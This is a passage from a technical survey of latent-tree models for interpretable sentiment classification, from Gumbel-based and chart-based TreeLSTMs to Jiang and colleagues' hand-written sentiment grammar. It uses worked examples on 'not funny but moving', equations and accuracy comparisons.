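The parser can also settle on the same shape for every sentence, which is a more serious problem for explanation. When Williams and colleagues retrained RL-SPINN, it produced almost entirely left-branching trees, such as [[[not funny] but] moving]. This is equivalent to reading from left to right, so a reader learns nothing from the tree about a particular review except its length. In *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019) attribute the problem to the composer learning faster than the parser. The composer adapts to whatever trees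 the parser happens to produce early on. Other trees then get poor rewards because the composer has had little training on them, and the parser stops exploring.

Maillard and Clark (2018), in *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers*, keep the shift and reduce actions but drop REINFORCE. Their parser starts by following the 50 best action sequences and narrows to 5 over the first two passes through the data. It uses the best sequence for the prediction, but the training signal reaches all of them. The trees were less uniform than RL-SPINN's, with a slight preference for left-branching.

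### Merging the best pair, again and again

Choi and colleagues' model, which Williams and colleagues call ST-Gumbel, has no stack. It repeats four steps until one constituent remains:

1. Run the TreeLSTM on every pair of neighbours to get a candidate parent for each.
2. Score each candidate by the dot product of its vector $h$ with a learned vector $q$.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
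4. Keep one candidate in place of its two children, and copy everything else unchanged.

After training, step 4 keeps the candidate with the highest score. With invented scores, the running review goes like this:

| Round | Candidate | Score | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not funny | 1.2 | 0.52 | yes |
| 1 | funny but | −0.5 | 0.09 | |
| 1 | but moving | 0.9 | 0.39 | |
| 2 | [not funny] but | 0.1 | 0.31 | |
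| 2 | but moving | 0.9 | 0.69 | yes |
| 3 | [not funny] [but moving] | any | 1.00 | yes |

"But moving" has the same score in both rounds because the vectors of its two words haven't changed. The third round has only one candidate.

During training, the model samples a candidate instead. It draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, converts it into Gumbel noise $g_i$, and adds this to the score $s_i$:

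$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad y_i = \frac{e^{(s_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

Picking the candidate with the highest noisy score is equivalent to drawing a candidate with the probabilities in the table. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the values $y_i$ are to a single 1 with 0s elsewhere. Choi and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.

If the draws in the first round are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the noisy scores are 1.01, −0.13 and 2.40, so "but moving" has the highest score. The values $y$ are 0.19, 0.06 and 0.75. The straight-through estimator uses these values differently for the prediction and the gradient. For the prediction, the model rounds them to 0, 0 and 1, so it merges only "but moving". The gradient is computed as if the model had used a blend of 19, 6 and 75 per cent. Because this blend changes smoothly with the scores, all three candidates receive a training signal.

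The gradient is therefore that of a computation the model didn't perform. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it biased but found that it works well in practice. Their 100-dimensional model reached 82.6 per cent accuracy on SNLI after 0.6 hours of training. They also report 90.7 per cent on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but that model was trained on labels for every phrase, not only for whole sentences.

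Merging in rounds also makes some trees more likely than others before any training. If all scores were equal, the balanced tree over four words would appear a third of the time, because two orders of merging produce it, and each of the other four would appear a sixth of the time. The procedure is greedy, so a bad merge in the first round stays in the tree.

In one of their improvements, Choi and colleagues run an ordinary LSTM, a network that reads in sequence, over the sentence from left to right before the first merge. This raised accuracy on SNLI from 81.8 to 82.6 per cent, but it makes the tree harder to interpret because the vector for "funny" already contains information about "not" before the tree joins them. The tree still shows the order in which the composer combined the vectors, although the words may have influenced each other earlier. *Unsupervised Learning of Explainable Parse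 Trees for Improved Generalisation* (2021) describes a variant in which the classifier applies attention to the composed constituents instead of relying on the top vector alone.

### Separate training for the parser and the composer

ST-Gumbel's parser scores the composer's own output, so any adjustment to one also affects the other. Havrylov and colleagues kept the procedure of merging pairs but gave the parser its own weights $\phi$ and the composer its own weights $\theta$. They also went back to REINFORCE, whose gradient is noisy but unbiased, and reduced the noise by comparing each sampled tree $t$ with the tree $\hat{t}$ that the parser would build without sampling:

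$$\nabla_\phi \approx \big[\ell(x, t) - \ell(x, \hat{t})\big]\; \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(t \mid x)$$

The loss $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label. Suppose the sampled tree for the running review is [not [funny [but moving]]], which gives "positive" a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 1.20. The balanced tree, which was not sampled, gives it a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22. Because the sampled tree's loss is 0.98 higher, training makes that tree less probable. Both trees are for the same sentence because long sentences tend to have high losses whatever the tree, so comparing against an average loss across sentences would penalize good merges in long ones.

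The other addition is proximal policy optimization, which lets the parser take several training steps on each batch but removes the incentive to change a tree's probability by more than a set proportion. This keeps the parser learning at close to the same speed as the composer. On ListOps, a set of nested arithmetic puzzles that each have one correct tree, accuracy was 99.2 per cent with all of these measures and 64.7 per cent when the parser and composer shared weights.

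The results on ordinary text were less encouraging. The parsers for sentiment and inference spread their probability over many trees, and the trees they produced were nearly balanced. A tree from such a parser is close to arbitrary, even though the composer follows it. Two of the four models for a larger inference dataset collapsed to left-branching trees, under settings that Havrylov and colleagues had chosen for best task performance. Accuracy on the sentiment treebank was 90.2 per cent, about the same as the 90.3 per cent they measured for ST-Gumbel.

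### Keeping every phrase in a chart

Another way to get a gradient is not to choose a tree at all. The model of Maillard, Clark and Yogatama (2017), in *Jointly Learning Sentence Embeddings and Syntax with Unsupervised Tree-LSTMs*, fills a chart with one cell for every run of adjacent words:

```
              not funny but moving
          not funny but   funny but moving
      not funny     funny but     but moving
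   not        funny         but         moving
```

The bottom row contains the word vectors, and each cell in the next row has only one possible pair of children. In the third row, "not funny but" can come from "not" and "funny but", or from "not funny" and "but". The model computes both candidates with the TreeLSTM and stores a weighted average of them. The top cell averages three candidates, one for each place where the sentence can split. The weights come from a learned vector $u$:

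$$e_i = \cos(u, h_i), \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{e_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{e_j/\tau}}, \qquad h = \sum_i s_i h_i$$

The same weights average the memory vectors. Every operation is smooth, so ordinary gradient training works throughout.

Trees that share a phrase also share its cell, so a sentence of $n$ words needs only $(n^3 - n)/6$ compositions, which is 10 for 4 words and 1,330 for 20. But each cell blends its candidates into one vector, and the next composition works on that blend, so the result is not an exact average over the 1.77 billion trees for a 20-word sentence. The inside algorithm can sum over all trees exactly, but it requires a tree's weight to be a product of weights for its parts, and the output of a TreeLSTM doesn't have that form.

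The temperature $\tau$ falls during training to push the averages towards a single choice. If the three candidates at the top have cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their weights are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22 at a temperature of 1, and 0.95, 0.05 and almost 0 at a temperature of 0.1. But Maillard and Clark noticed that the trained model still sometimes gave substantial weight to several candidates, so its prediction drew on several trees at once. They added a straight-through estimator to force a single choice, and accuracy on the development data hardly changed. This suggests that the model didn't need the blending to perform well, though the blending would have made any single tree an incomplete explanation.

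The chart is also slow. Maillard and colleagues' model took a week and a half to train on SNLI, though this was on a CPU. Its accuracy was 81.6 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for the same composer with conventional parse trees.

*Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to the stack. Its model reads from left to right and uses attention to spread each operation over several memory positions. It does this both during and after training, so a separate procedure has to infer an approximate tree from the attention weights.

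### A few trees, or a noisy best tree

A compromise between one tree and all of them is to average over a handful. *SparseMAP* (2018) introduces a method for this, and Niculae and colleagues apply it to latent trees. They treat the choice of tree as a search for the best way $q$ of distributing probability over the trees:

$$p = \arg\max_q \; \sum_t q(t)\, f(t) \;-\; \Omega(q)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the parser's score for a tree and $\Omega$ is a penalty. With no penalty, all the probability goes to the best tree and the gradient disappears. With $\Omega(q) = \sum_t q(t) \log q(t)$, the result is a softmax, which gives every tree some probability. SparseMAP penalizes the squared probabilities of individual links in the trees, which gives most trees a probability of exactly zero.

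Sparsemax, the simpler version for a plain list of options, shows this effect most simply. For the scores 1.2, −0.5 and 0.9 from the merging example, softmax gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.09 and 0.39, and sparsemax gives 0.65, 0 and 0.35. The option with zero probability needs no further computation, and the other two probabilities still vary smoothly with their scores.

Niculae and colleagues use dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on instead of grouping words into constituents. The composer runs once for every tree with a non-zero probability, and the model averages the predictions. One review had sixteen such trees. On the sentiment treebank, this method reached 84.73 per cent accuracy, against 83.25 per cent with trees from a conventional parser and 83.96 per cent with a flat tree that links every word directly to the top. The flat tree received 28.9 per cent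 of the probability on average, which suggests that how words were linked often made little difference to the task.

Corro and Titov (2019), in *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming*, also use dependency trees, but they sample one at a time. They add Gumbel noise $g_a$ to the score $w_a$ of each possible link $a$, and look for the best complete tree:

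$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \sum_{a \in t} (w_a + g_a)$$

This search considers the whole tree, whereas ST-Gumbel commits to one merge at a time. The parsing algorithm repeatedly chooses between ways of covering a stretch of text, and Corro and Titov replace each choice with a softmax to obtain a gradient. The tree therefore has fractional links during training. Their composer is a graph network, which updates each word's vector from the words it is linked to.

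On a synthetic task with known trees, this model recovered 99.7 per cent of the links. Without the noise, it recovered only 83.2 per cent, but its accuracy on the task was still 98.1 per cent. Corro and Titov suspect that the network below the parser had already solved the task and that the tree encoded its answer, much as a selector's choice of words can encode a label. On the sentiment treebank, their model reached 84.6 per cent accuracy, but a simple model based on pairs of adjacent words reaches 83.1 per cent. They conclude that this dataset may be poorly suited to testing whether a model has learned structure.

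### A parser that learns from raw text first

Sentence labels contain little information about trees. A positive-or-negative label distinguishes only two cases, while a 20-word review has 1.77 billion possible trees. Hu and colleagues therefore build on *Fast-R2D2* (2022), whose parser first learns from unlabeled text. This training is self-supervised, meaning the text provides the targets, as when BERT predicts hidden words. Neither people nor another parser supplies trees.

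The parser works from the top down. It finds the best place to split the sentence, then splits each part until only single words remain. For the running review, it might split after "funny", which leaves two halves that can each split in only one way. The Transformer then combines the vectors from the bottom up along the same tree. In the basic version, each word's vector starts without context, so "not" and "funny" first affect each other at the node that joins them. The tree is therefore a more complete record of how the words combined than it would be if an LSTM had processed the sentence first.

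Hu and colleagues pretrained the model on 110 million word pieces from Wikipedia. They kept the self-supervised objective when they went on to train the classifier:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-supervised}}$$

The classification loss treats the parser's best tree as fixed. By itself, it presumably can't show whether another tree would have worked better for the task, so the tree's shape depends mainly on the raw text. This doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. A classifier that used only the top vector of Fast-R2D2 reached 90.0 per cent on the two-class sentiment treebank, compared with 89.5 per cent for BERT pretrained on the same text.

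Learning from raw text can also be unstable. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, trained a model to compress a sentence into one small vector by merging neighbours, and then to reconstruct the sentence from it. The sentences had two to eight words and came from an artificial grammar. Across runs that differed only in their random starting point, the share of grammatically valid trees ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. Kemal and Lieck raised the average to 93 per cent by training many models, keeping the one-third that agreed most with the others, and training a new model on their combined trees. They also cite DIORA, an earlier model of this general type whose results varied little between runs, so the instability may come from their particular design.

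### What each method can show a reader

| Model | What the final prediction uses | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Yogatama and colleagues; Choi and colleagues; Havrylov and colleagues | One tree from a parser that learned from the task | That tree |
| Maillard and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | Blended vectors | An approximate tree, inferred from the largest weights |
| Niculae and colleagues | The average prediction from a few trees | All of those trees, with their weights |
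| Hu and colleagues | One tree from a parser that learned mainly from raw text | That tree |

When a model blends vectors, a single tree would simplify what the model did, just as LIME's weighted sum simplifies a classifier. Niculae and colleagues' model avoids this, but a reader may have to look at sixteen trees for one short review.

A single tree from ST-Gumbel or Fast-R2D2 shows the order in which the composer combined the vectors, but the reasons for that order differ between the two models. ST-Gumbel learned to join "not" and "funny" because doing so helped predict the labels, or because of some accident of training. Fast-R2D2 may join them because they form a common pattern in Wikipedia, whether or not that helps classification.

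All of these trees are untagged, so nothing on them marks "not funny" as negative.

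## How does a grammar of sentiment turn the tree into an explanation?

The most direct way to get a label for "not funny" is to ask people for one. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) did this to create the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which they introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They ran a conventional parser over 11,855 sentences from film reviews and paid people online to rate the 215,154 phrases in the resulting trees, with three judges per phrase. The judges rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence couldn't influence them.

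These labels let a network learn the polarity of every node directly. Socher and colleagues trained one that correctly classified 85.4 per cent of whole sentences as positive or negative, while earlier systems had reached about 80 per cent at most. It had more trouble with sentences like the review in the running example. The test data included 131 "X but Y" sentences whose halves differed in sentiment, and the network got both halves and their combination right in only 41 per cent of them.

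Dong, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *A Statistical Parsing Framework for Sentiment Classification*, avoided the cost of rating phrases. Their program learns a grammar from sentences that have only an overall label. It collects frequent fragments, such as "funny" and "is not funny", and counts how often each occurs in positive and negative reviews. If "is not" regularly reverses the polarity of the words after it, the program adds a rule that "is not" plus a positive phrase makes a negative phrase. It also learns a formula for the strength of the result:

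$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{not good}) = h\big(\theta_0 + \theta_1\, P(\text{positive} \mid \text{good})\big)$$

The function $h$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, $\theta_0$ shifts the strength by a fixed amount, and $\theta_1$ scales it. In their main example, "good" is positive with a strength of 0.87 and "very good" is positive with 0.93. "Not very good" is negative with a strength of 0.63, and "the movie is not very good, but i still like it" is positive with 0.76.

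This grammar has only two polarities, so "the movie is" has to count as mildly positive, at 0.52. It also has glue rules, which can join any two phrases. When a glue rule joins a positive phrase to a negative one, the result takes the polarity of the stronger phrase, and the tree contains no linguistic reason for this.

Jiang and colleagues went back to writing the rules by hand, but let a neural network learn when to apply them.

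### Eleven labels and 62 rules

The grammar has eleven labels. A single word can have any of the first seven, and only phrases can have the last four:

| Label | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P, N, O | positive, negative, neutral | "moving", "dull", "film" |
| D | negator | "not", "never", "without" |
| I | irrealis blocker | "would", "should", "if" |
| + | priority riser | "but", "however", "yet" |
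| − | priority reducer | "although", "despite" |
| P⁺, N⁺ | positive or negative, with raised priority | "but moving" |
| P⁻, N⁻ | positive or negative, with lowered priority | "although moving" |

"Irrealis" is a linguistic term for what a speaker presents as possible rather than actual. A reviewer who writes "it should be funny" hasn't called the film funny, so the blocker "should" cancels the praise.

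With only P, N and O, "a funny" would need the rule O P → P and "not funny" would need O P → N, so the same two labels would lead to opposite results. Giving "not" its own label removes the ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues' standard for a good rule is that the labels of the parts should determine the label of the whole.

Of the 62 rules, 51 join two constituents. They come in four kinds:

| Kind | Rules | Example | What it does |
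|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity propagation | 7 | O P → P | passes a polarity up past neutral words, or joins two equal polarities |
| Negation | 4 | D P → N | reverses a polarity |
| Conflict resolution | 36 | N P⁺ → P | raises or lowers priority, and settles which half wins |
| Irrealis blocking | 4 | I P → O | cancels a polarity |

Conflict resolution needs so many rules because it takes two steps. Twenty-four rules assign a priority or preserve it when a phrase combines with neutral words, and the other twelve determine the result when a positive phrase combines with a negative one. At least one of those two phrases must have a raised or lowered priority, because the grammar has no rule for joining a plain P to a plain N.

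Jiang and colleagues' appendix lists both N⁺ and N⁻ as results for N +. The second rule is almost certainly a misprint for N − → N⁻, because it appears among the rules for priority reducers. With that correction, every permitted pair has exactly one result, so anyone who has the word labels and the brackets can work out the classification by hand.

The remaining eleven rules apply to single words, before any are joined. Seven leave a word's label as it is, and four turn a negator, blocker, riser or reducer into a neutral word. This label-cancelling layer is meant for function words that the network has misrecognized, but some ordinary sentences also need it. In "not dull but moving", "not dull" is P and "but moving" is P⁺, and no rule joins them. The natural tree only works if the layer first makes "but" neutral, so that both halves are plain P.

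### From trees to a probability

Unlike in the untagged models, the verdict here is simply the label at the top of the tree, so the probability of a verdict is the total probability of all the trees that end in it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_x(y)} p(t \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{T}_x(y)$ is the set of all semantic trees over the text $x$ that have $y$, either P or N, at the top.

To give each tree a probability, the model treats it as a set of anchored rules. An anchored rule is a rule together with the place in the sentence where it applies, such as "D P → N over the first two words". Each anchored rule $a$ gets a score $s(a)$, and the probability of the tree depends on the sum of its scores:

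$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_{a \in t} e^{s(a)} = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\Big(\sum_{a \in t} s(a)\Big)$$

This is called a Gibbs distribution, and it is a softmax over whole trees. The constant $Z(x)$ is the sum of the same exponentials over all the trees for the sentence, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The score of a rule that joins two constituents has three parts:

$$s(a) = r(BC \to A) + \ell(A, i, j) + g(i, j)$$

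Here $a$ is the anchored rule $B_{ik}\,C_{kj} \to A_{ij}$, where $B$ covers the words between positions $i$ and $k$, $C$ covers those between $k$ and $j$, and $A$ covers both spans.

- The rule score $r$ is one learned number per rule and is the same in every sentence. It measures how readily the model uses D P → N in general.
- The label score $\ell$ measures how well the label suits these particular words, for example how negative "not funny" seems.
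- The span score $g$ measures whether the words belong together at all, whatever their label.

The last two kinds of score are weighted sums of the entries of the constituent's vector, which is the average of its words' vectors from the top layer of an encoder. A fourth kind, for labeling a single word, comes from the encoder's first layer. Jiang and colleagues chose a low layer because recognizing a negator is easier than deciding whether to cancel it.

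The encoder can be BERT or a BiLSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Both mix information between words before the grammar applies. The scores therefore depend on context even though the rules are context-free. For example, the vectors for "but moving" already contain some information from "not funny".

### Adding up every tree

Because a tree's weight is now the product of its parts' weights, the model can use the inside algorithm to compute the exact sum of the weights of all the trees for a sentence. The algorithm does the calculation for each phrase once and reuses it for every tree that contains the phrase.

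The algorithm fills a chart from the bottom up. For each run of words and each label $A$, it stores the total weight $\alpha$ of all the ways to build that label over those words:

$$\alpha(A_{ij}) = \sum_{BC \to A}\;\sum_{i<k<j} e^{s(B_{ik} C_{kj} \to A_{ij})}\;\alpha(B_{ik})\;\alpha(C_{kj})$$

The sums run over every rule that produces $A$ and every place $k$ where the words can split. For a single word, $\alpha$ is just the weight of giving it that label. When the chart is full, the probability of a positive verdict is the positive share of the top cell:

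$$p(\text{P} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha(\text{P})}{\alpha(\text{P}) + \alpha(\text{N})}$$

The computation takes time of order $|\mathcal{R}|\,T^3$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rules and $T$ the number of words. A 20-word sentence has 1,330 combinations of a phrase and a split, and trying 51 rules on each takes 67,830 small multiplications. Doubling the sentence's length multiplies the work by about eight. For a long document, Jiang and colleagues therefore process each sentence separately and combine the results with attention weights. They acknowledge that this ignores how one sentence can affect the sentiment of another. The reader also gets a separate tree for each sentence, with only an attention weight to show how much that sentence mattered.

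### Two ways to read "not funny but moving"

Suppose the model has settled on the labels D, P, + and P for the four words, and leave out the label-cancelling layer. Only two of the five possible bracketings then produce a verdict:

| Bracketing | Rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| [[not funny] [but moving]] | D P → N, then + P → P⁺, then N P⁺ → P | positive |
| [[[not funny] but] moving] | D P → N, then N + → N⁺, then N⁺ P → N | negative |
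|  moving] | P + → P⁺, then no rule for D P⁺ | none |
| [not [[funny but] moving]] | P + → P⁺, then no rule for P⁺ P | none |
| [not [funny [but moving]]] | + P → P⁺, then no rule for P P⁺ | none |

The last bracketing is the reading "neither funny nor moving". The label-cancelling layer would bring it back by making "but" neutral.

The second bracketing is bad English because "but" raises the phrase before it instead of the one after it. The grammar permits this because Jiang and colleagues made all the rules work in either order. Some function words do follow the phrase they modify, as in "it is slow, though", whereas "but" doesn't. Dong and colleagues' rule for the same construction fixes "but" between the two halves, so it can't produce this error.

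The scores therefore have to choose between the two readings. Here are some invented ones:

| Constituent | Rule | Rule score | Label score | Span score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not funny | D P → N | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| but moving | + P → P⁺ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| whole review, positive | N P⁺ → P | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| not funny but | N + → N⁺ | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
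| whole review, negative | N⁺ P → N | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The positive tree uses the first three rows, for a total of 1.7 + 1.8 + 1.5 = 5.0. The negative tree uses the first row and the last two, for a total of 1.7 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.4. The scores for the single words are the same in both trees, so they cancel out, and the chart can start from a weight of 1 for each word:

```
                  P 148.4   N 11.0
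             N+ 4.5          (empty)
       N 5.5        P+ 0.7        P+ 6.0
  D 1         P 1          + 1          P 1
  not        funny         but         moving
```

The weight for "not funny" is $e^{1.7} = 5.5$, and the weight for "but moving" is $e^{1.8} = 6.0$. In the top cell, multiplying those two weights by $e^{1.5}$ gives 148.4 for P. "Funny but" has a weight of 0.7, from another invented score, but no larger phrase can be built from it. The probability of a positive verdict is 148.4 / (148.4 + 11.0), or 0.93.

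The bracketing alone can change the classification. If the span score for "not funny but" were 2.4 instead of −0.6, the negative tree would total 5.4 and the review would be classified as negative with a probability of 0.60, even though the words and their labels would be the same.

Training on the label "positive" adjusts each score by a simple amount. The gradient for an anchored rule is its probability among the positive trees minus its probability among all trees:

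$$\frac{\partial \log p(\text{P} \mid x)}{\partial s(a)} = p(a \mid x, \text{P}) - p(a \mid x)$$

The gradient for "but moving" as P⁺ is 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, so its score goes up. For "not funny but" as N⁺, it is 0 − 0.07 = −0.07, so its score goes down. For "not funny" as N, it is 1 − 1 = 0, because both trees contain that phrase and the sentence label therefore provides no evidence about whether it belongs there. Training doesn't require sampling trees or using a straight-through estimator, because the sum over trees is smooth.

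### Which tree the reader sees

The prediction adds up the probabilities of many trees, but the reader sees only one tree. The model first picks the verdict with the higher total, then uses the Cocke-Kasami-Younger (CKY) algorithm to find the most probable tree with that verdict at the top. CKY fills the same chart as the inside algorithm, but it keeps the most probable way to build each label instead of the sum of all ways, and it records the rule and split used. Following those choices down from the top gives the tree.

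In the invented example, the displayed tree has 93 per cent of the probability, so it is a fair summary. A displayed tree can also be a poor summary. Suppose three positive trees have a probability of 0.2 each and one negative tree has 0.4. The verdict is positive, by 0.6 to 0.4, so the reader sees a positive tree with a probability of only 0.2, although the most probable tree is negative. Showing the tree's probability beside it would at least reveal such cases.

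### What the lexicon and the parser contribute

The rules allow trees with nonsensical labels. In any sentence, the model can label one word positive or negative and all the others neutral, and polarity propagation will carry that word's label to the top through any bracketing. Jiang and colleagues point out that BERT might give the polarity to its summary marker and label every real word neutral. The tree would then explain nothing, even if the verdict were right.

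They therefore add two losses to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \omega_{\text{cls}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \omega_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} + \omega_{\text{str}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{str}}$$

The weights $\omega$ set how much each loss counts.

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ trains the model to label single words. A softmax turns a word's seven label scores into probabilities, and the loss penalizes the model when the word's label in a lexicon gets a low probability. Positive and negative words come from SentiWordNet, a sentiment lexicon, and neutral words from standard lists of very common words. Jiang and colleagues drew on earlier research to compile their own list of fewer than fifty functional words, including "not" and "but". Words in none of these sources don't contribute to this loss.

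The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{str}}$ trains the model to group words. The Berkeley parser, which was trained on sentences that linguists had parsed by hand, produces a tree for each training sentence. Jiang and colleagues remove the tree's labels, make it binary, and train the span scores to make that tree probable.

The conversion may cause trouble for sentences with "but". Parsers of this type usually treat "not funny but moving" as one phrase with three parts: "not funny", "but" and "moving". Jiang and colleagues make such phrases binary by branching to the left, which would give [[[not funny] but] moving], the bracketing that leads to the negative verdict. The loss would then raise the span score for "not funny but", while the classification loss would lower it.

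The semantic tree is still latent, in the sense that no training sentence has a complete one. But the lexicon identifies "not" as a negator, the parser identifies "not funny" as a phrase, and people wrote the rule that combines them. Jiang and colleagues' model mainly uses the labels of whole sentences to learn how to weigh competing derivations and what to do with words that aren't in the lexicon. Dong and colleagues' program, by contrast, learned both its dictionary and its negation rules from such labels.

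This help is probably necessary for now, because without the two extra losses the grammar made both encoders slightly less accurate than they were on their own.

### Accuracy with and without the grammar

Jiang and colleagues tested the grammar on two sets of film reviews. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and MR is the older collection of 10,662 review snippets from which Socher and colleagues built the treebank. Jiang and colleagues also used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, training the model on one type of product and testing it on another, in twelve combinations.

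| Accuracy, per cent | BiLSTM | with grammar | BERT | with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, trained on sentences | 87.52 | 88.03 | 92.25 | 92.31 |
| SST-2, trained on phrases too | 89.68 | 90.06 | 93.52 | 93.96 |
| MR | 83.27 | 83.41 | 87.65 | 88.16 |
| Amazon, average of 12 transfers | 78.08 | 79.66 | 88.25 | 88.29 |

The grammar is ahead in every column, but mostly by very little. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences, so the improvement in the first row is about nine sentences for the BiLSTM and one for BERT, and either could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues admit that the gains aren't large, but argue that the accuracy is sufficient because their aim was interpretability.

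The grammar also has no clear advantage over untagged trees. Trained on phrases, the BiLSTM with the grammar reached 90.06 per cent, compared with 90.7 for Choi and colleagues' model and 90.2 for Havrylov and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues take the generally similar scores as a sign that a network can handle composition well without composing its vectors along a tree.

The largest gain was in the Amazon tests with the BiLSTM, where nine of the twelve combinations improved. When the model was trained on kitchenware reviews and tested on book reviews, accuracy rose from 71.65 to 75.80 per cent. Jiang and colleagues explain that "not" and "but" work the same way in reviews of any product, so a model with rules for them depends less on the vocabulary of the products it was trained on. With BERT, seven combinations improved and five got worse, and the average hardly changed. They explain that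 BERT had already gained this kind of general knowledge in pretraining.

These scores are dated, since a BiLSTM trained from scratch was already an outdated baseline in 2023 and encoders stronger than BERT-base have long been available. The Amazon results suggest that the grammar would help transfer little, if at all, with any well-pretrained encoder. The finding most likely to last is that a classifier can use an explicit grammar without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

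Jiang and colleagues also tested a looser grammar, replacing their rules with glue rules, under which any two of P, N and O can combine into any of the three. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 88.03 to 87.42 per cent with the BiLSTM and from 92.31 to 92.20 per cent with BERT, differences of again only about eleven and two sentences. The better argument against glue rules is that they explain so little. If P and N can combine into either P or N, the tree records the outcome but does not explain it. Jiang and colleagues expect a model trained only on sentence labels to overuse such rules, so that its semantic trees turn into ordinary sentiment trees.

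### How often the rules apply

To find out how much of the language the rules cover, Jiang and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random from each film-review dataset and counted which kinds of composition occurred:

| Dataset | Polarity propagation | Negation | Conflict resolution | Irrealis blocking | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| MR | 96 | 18 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

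These counts imply that the rules cover 97 sentences from SST-2 and 96 from MR. The paper's text has 98 for MR, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

The coverage is high mainly because polarity propagation is so common. Negation, conflict resolution and irrealis blocking occur only 42 times in the SST-2 sample, so at least 55 of the 97 covered sentences need only polarity propagation. For MR, at least 49 of 96 do. In about half of all reviews, then, the semantic tree shows nothing that a sentiment tree wouldn't. Its advantage is in the other half, where word scores also work least well.

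The count also concerns what the rules can express. It doesn't measure how often the trained model finds the right derivation.

### Sentiment that doesn't follow the rules

Some of the rules are too coarse even for the constructions they were written for. The rule D N → P turns every negated criticism into praise. Socher and colleagues found that negating a negative sentence makes it less negative but not necessarily positive. "The movie was not terrible" means only that the movie was less bad than a terrible one. The semantic tree has no label for "less negative", and if "not terrible" is the whole review, the natural derivation uses D N → P.

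Irrealis blocking has a similar problem, because the grammar treats all blockers alike and has them cancel a polarity completely. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that modals such as "would" change sentiment less than negators do, and that individual modifiers behave differently. The grammar also lists "barely", "hardly" and "few" as full negators, and has no label for "very". Dong and colleagues' formula could represent such differences because it learns a separate shift and scale for each rule. Jiang and colleagues gave up degrees of sentiment to get steps that a reader can check.

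Phrases that mix praise and criticism without a connecting word are harder still. Dong and colleagues mention "effective torture", which is negative although "effective" is usually praise. In the semantic grammar, a plain P can't join a plain N, so the model has to give one of the two words a different label. Simple rules don't work well either. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (2018) finds that neither the last word nor the most strongly polar word predicts the sentiment of such phrases well.

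Idioms violate the assumption that the polarity of a phrase depends on its parts. In *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, Hwang and Hidey calculated a score for each idiom from its words and found no discernible relation between these scores and people's ratings of the whole idioms. *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (2023) gives the example of "drop dead gorgeous". One network in its experiments receives only the sentiment of each word, not the word itself, so it could hardly learn that "drop dead" strengthens the compliment.

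Jiang and colleagues' model might still classify such a phrase correctly, since its encoder receives the words and can recognize the idiom. But it would have to fit the idiom into the grammar, perhaps by labelling "drop" and "dead" as neutral. The reader would then see a tidy derivation in which the positive sentiment came from "gorgeous" alone.

Sarcasm would produce an even more misleading tree. Suppose a reviewer writes "a triumph, truly moving" about a film they hated. Every part is positive, and the grammar can only combine two positive phrases into a positive one. If the encoder detects the sarcasm, the model can classify the review correctly only by mislabeling words, such as "triumph" as negative and "moving" as neutral, and nothing in the tree would mark the review as sarcastic.

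The model still produces a complete derivation in all these cases, because each word can have any of seven labels and every sentence has at least one derivation for either verdict. Readers therefore can't rely on a missing or incomplete tree to show that the grammar has failed. They can sometimes notice an odd label, such as a negative "triumph", but could easily overlook a neutral "dead".

The grammar is also tied to one task, because its labels and rules describe how opinions combine, and to one language, because its word lists are in English. Sorting a news archive into a dozen categories would need a new grammar, and it is hard to imagine what rule would combine a phrase about sport with a phrase about politics. Spoken commands would also be difficult, because one sentence can contain two requests and need two labels, but the semantic tree has only one label at its root.

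## How can every phrase in the tree be given a class label?

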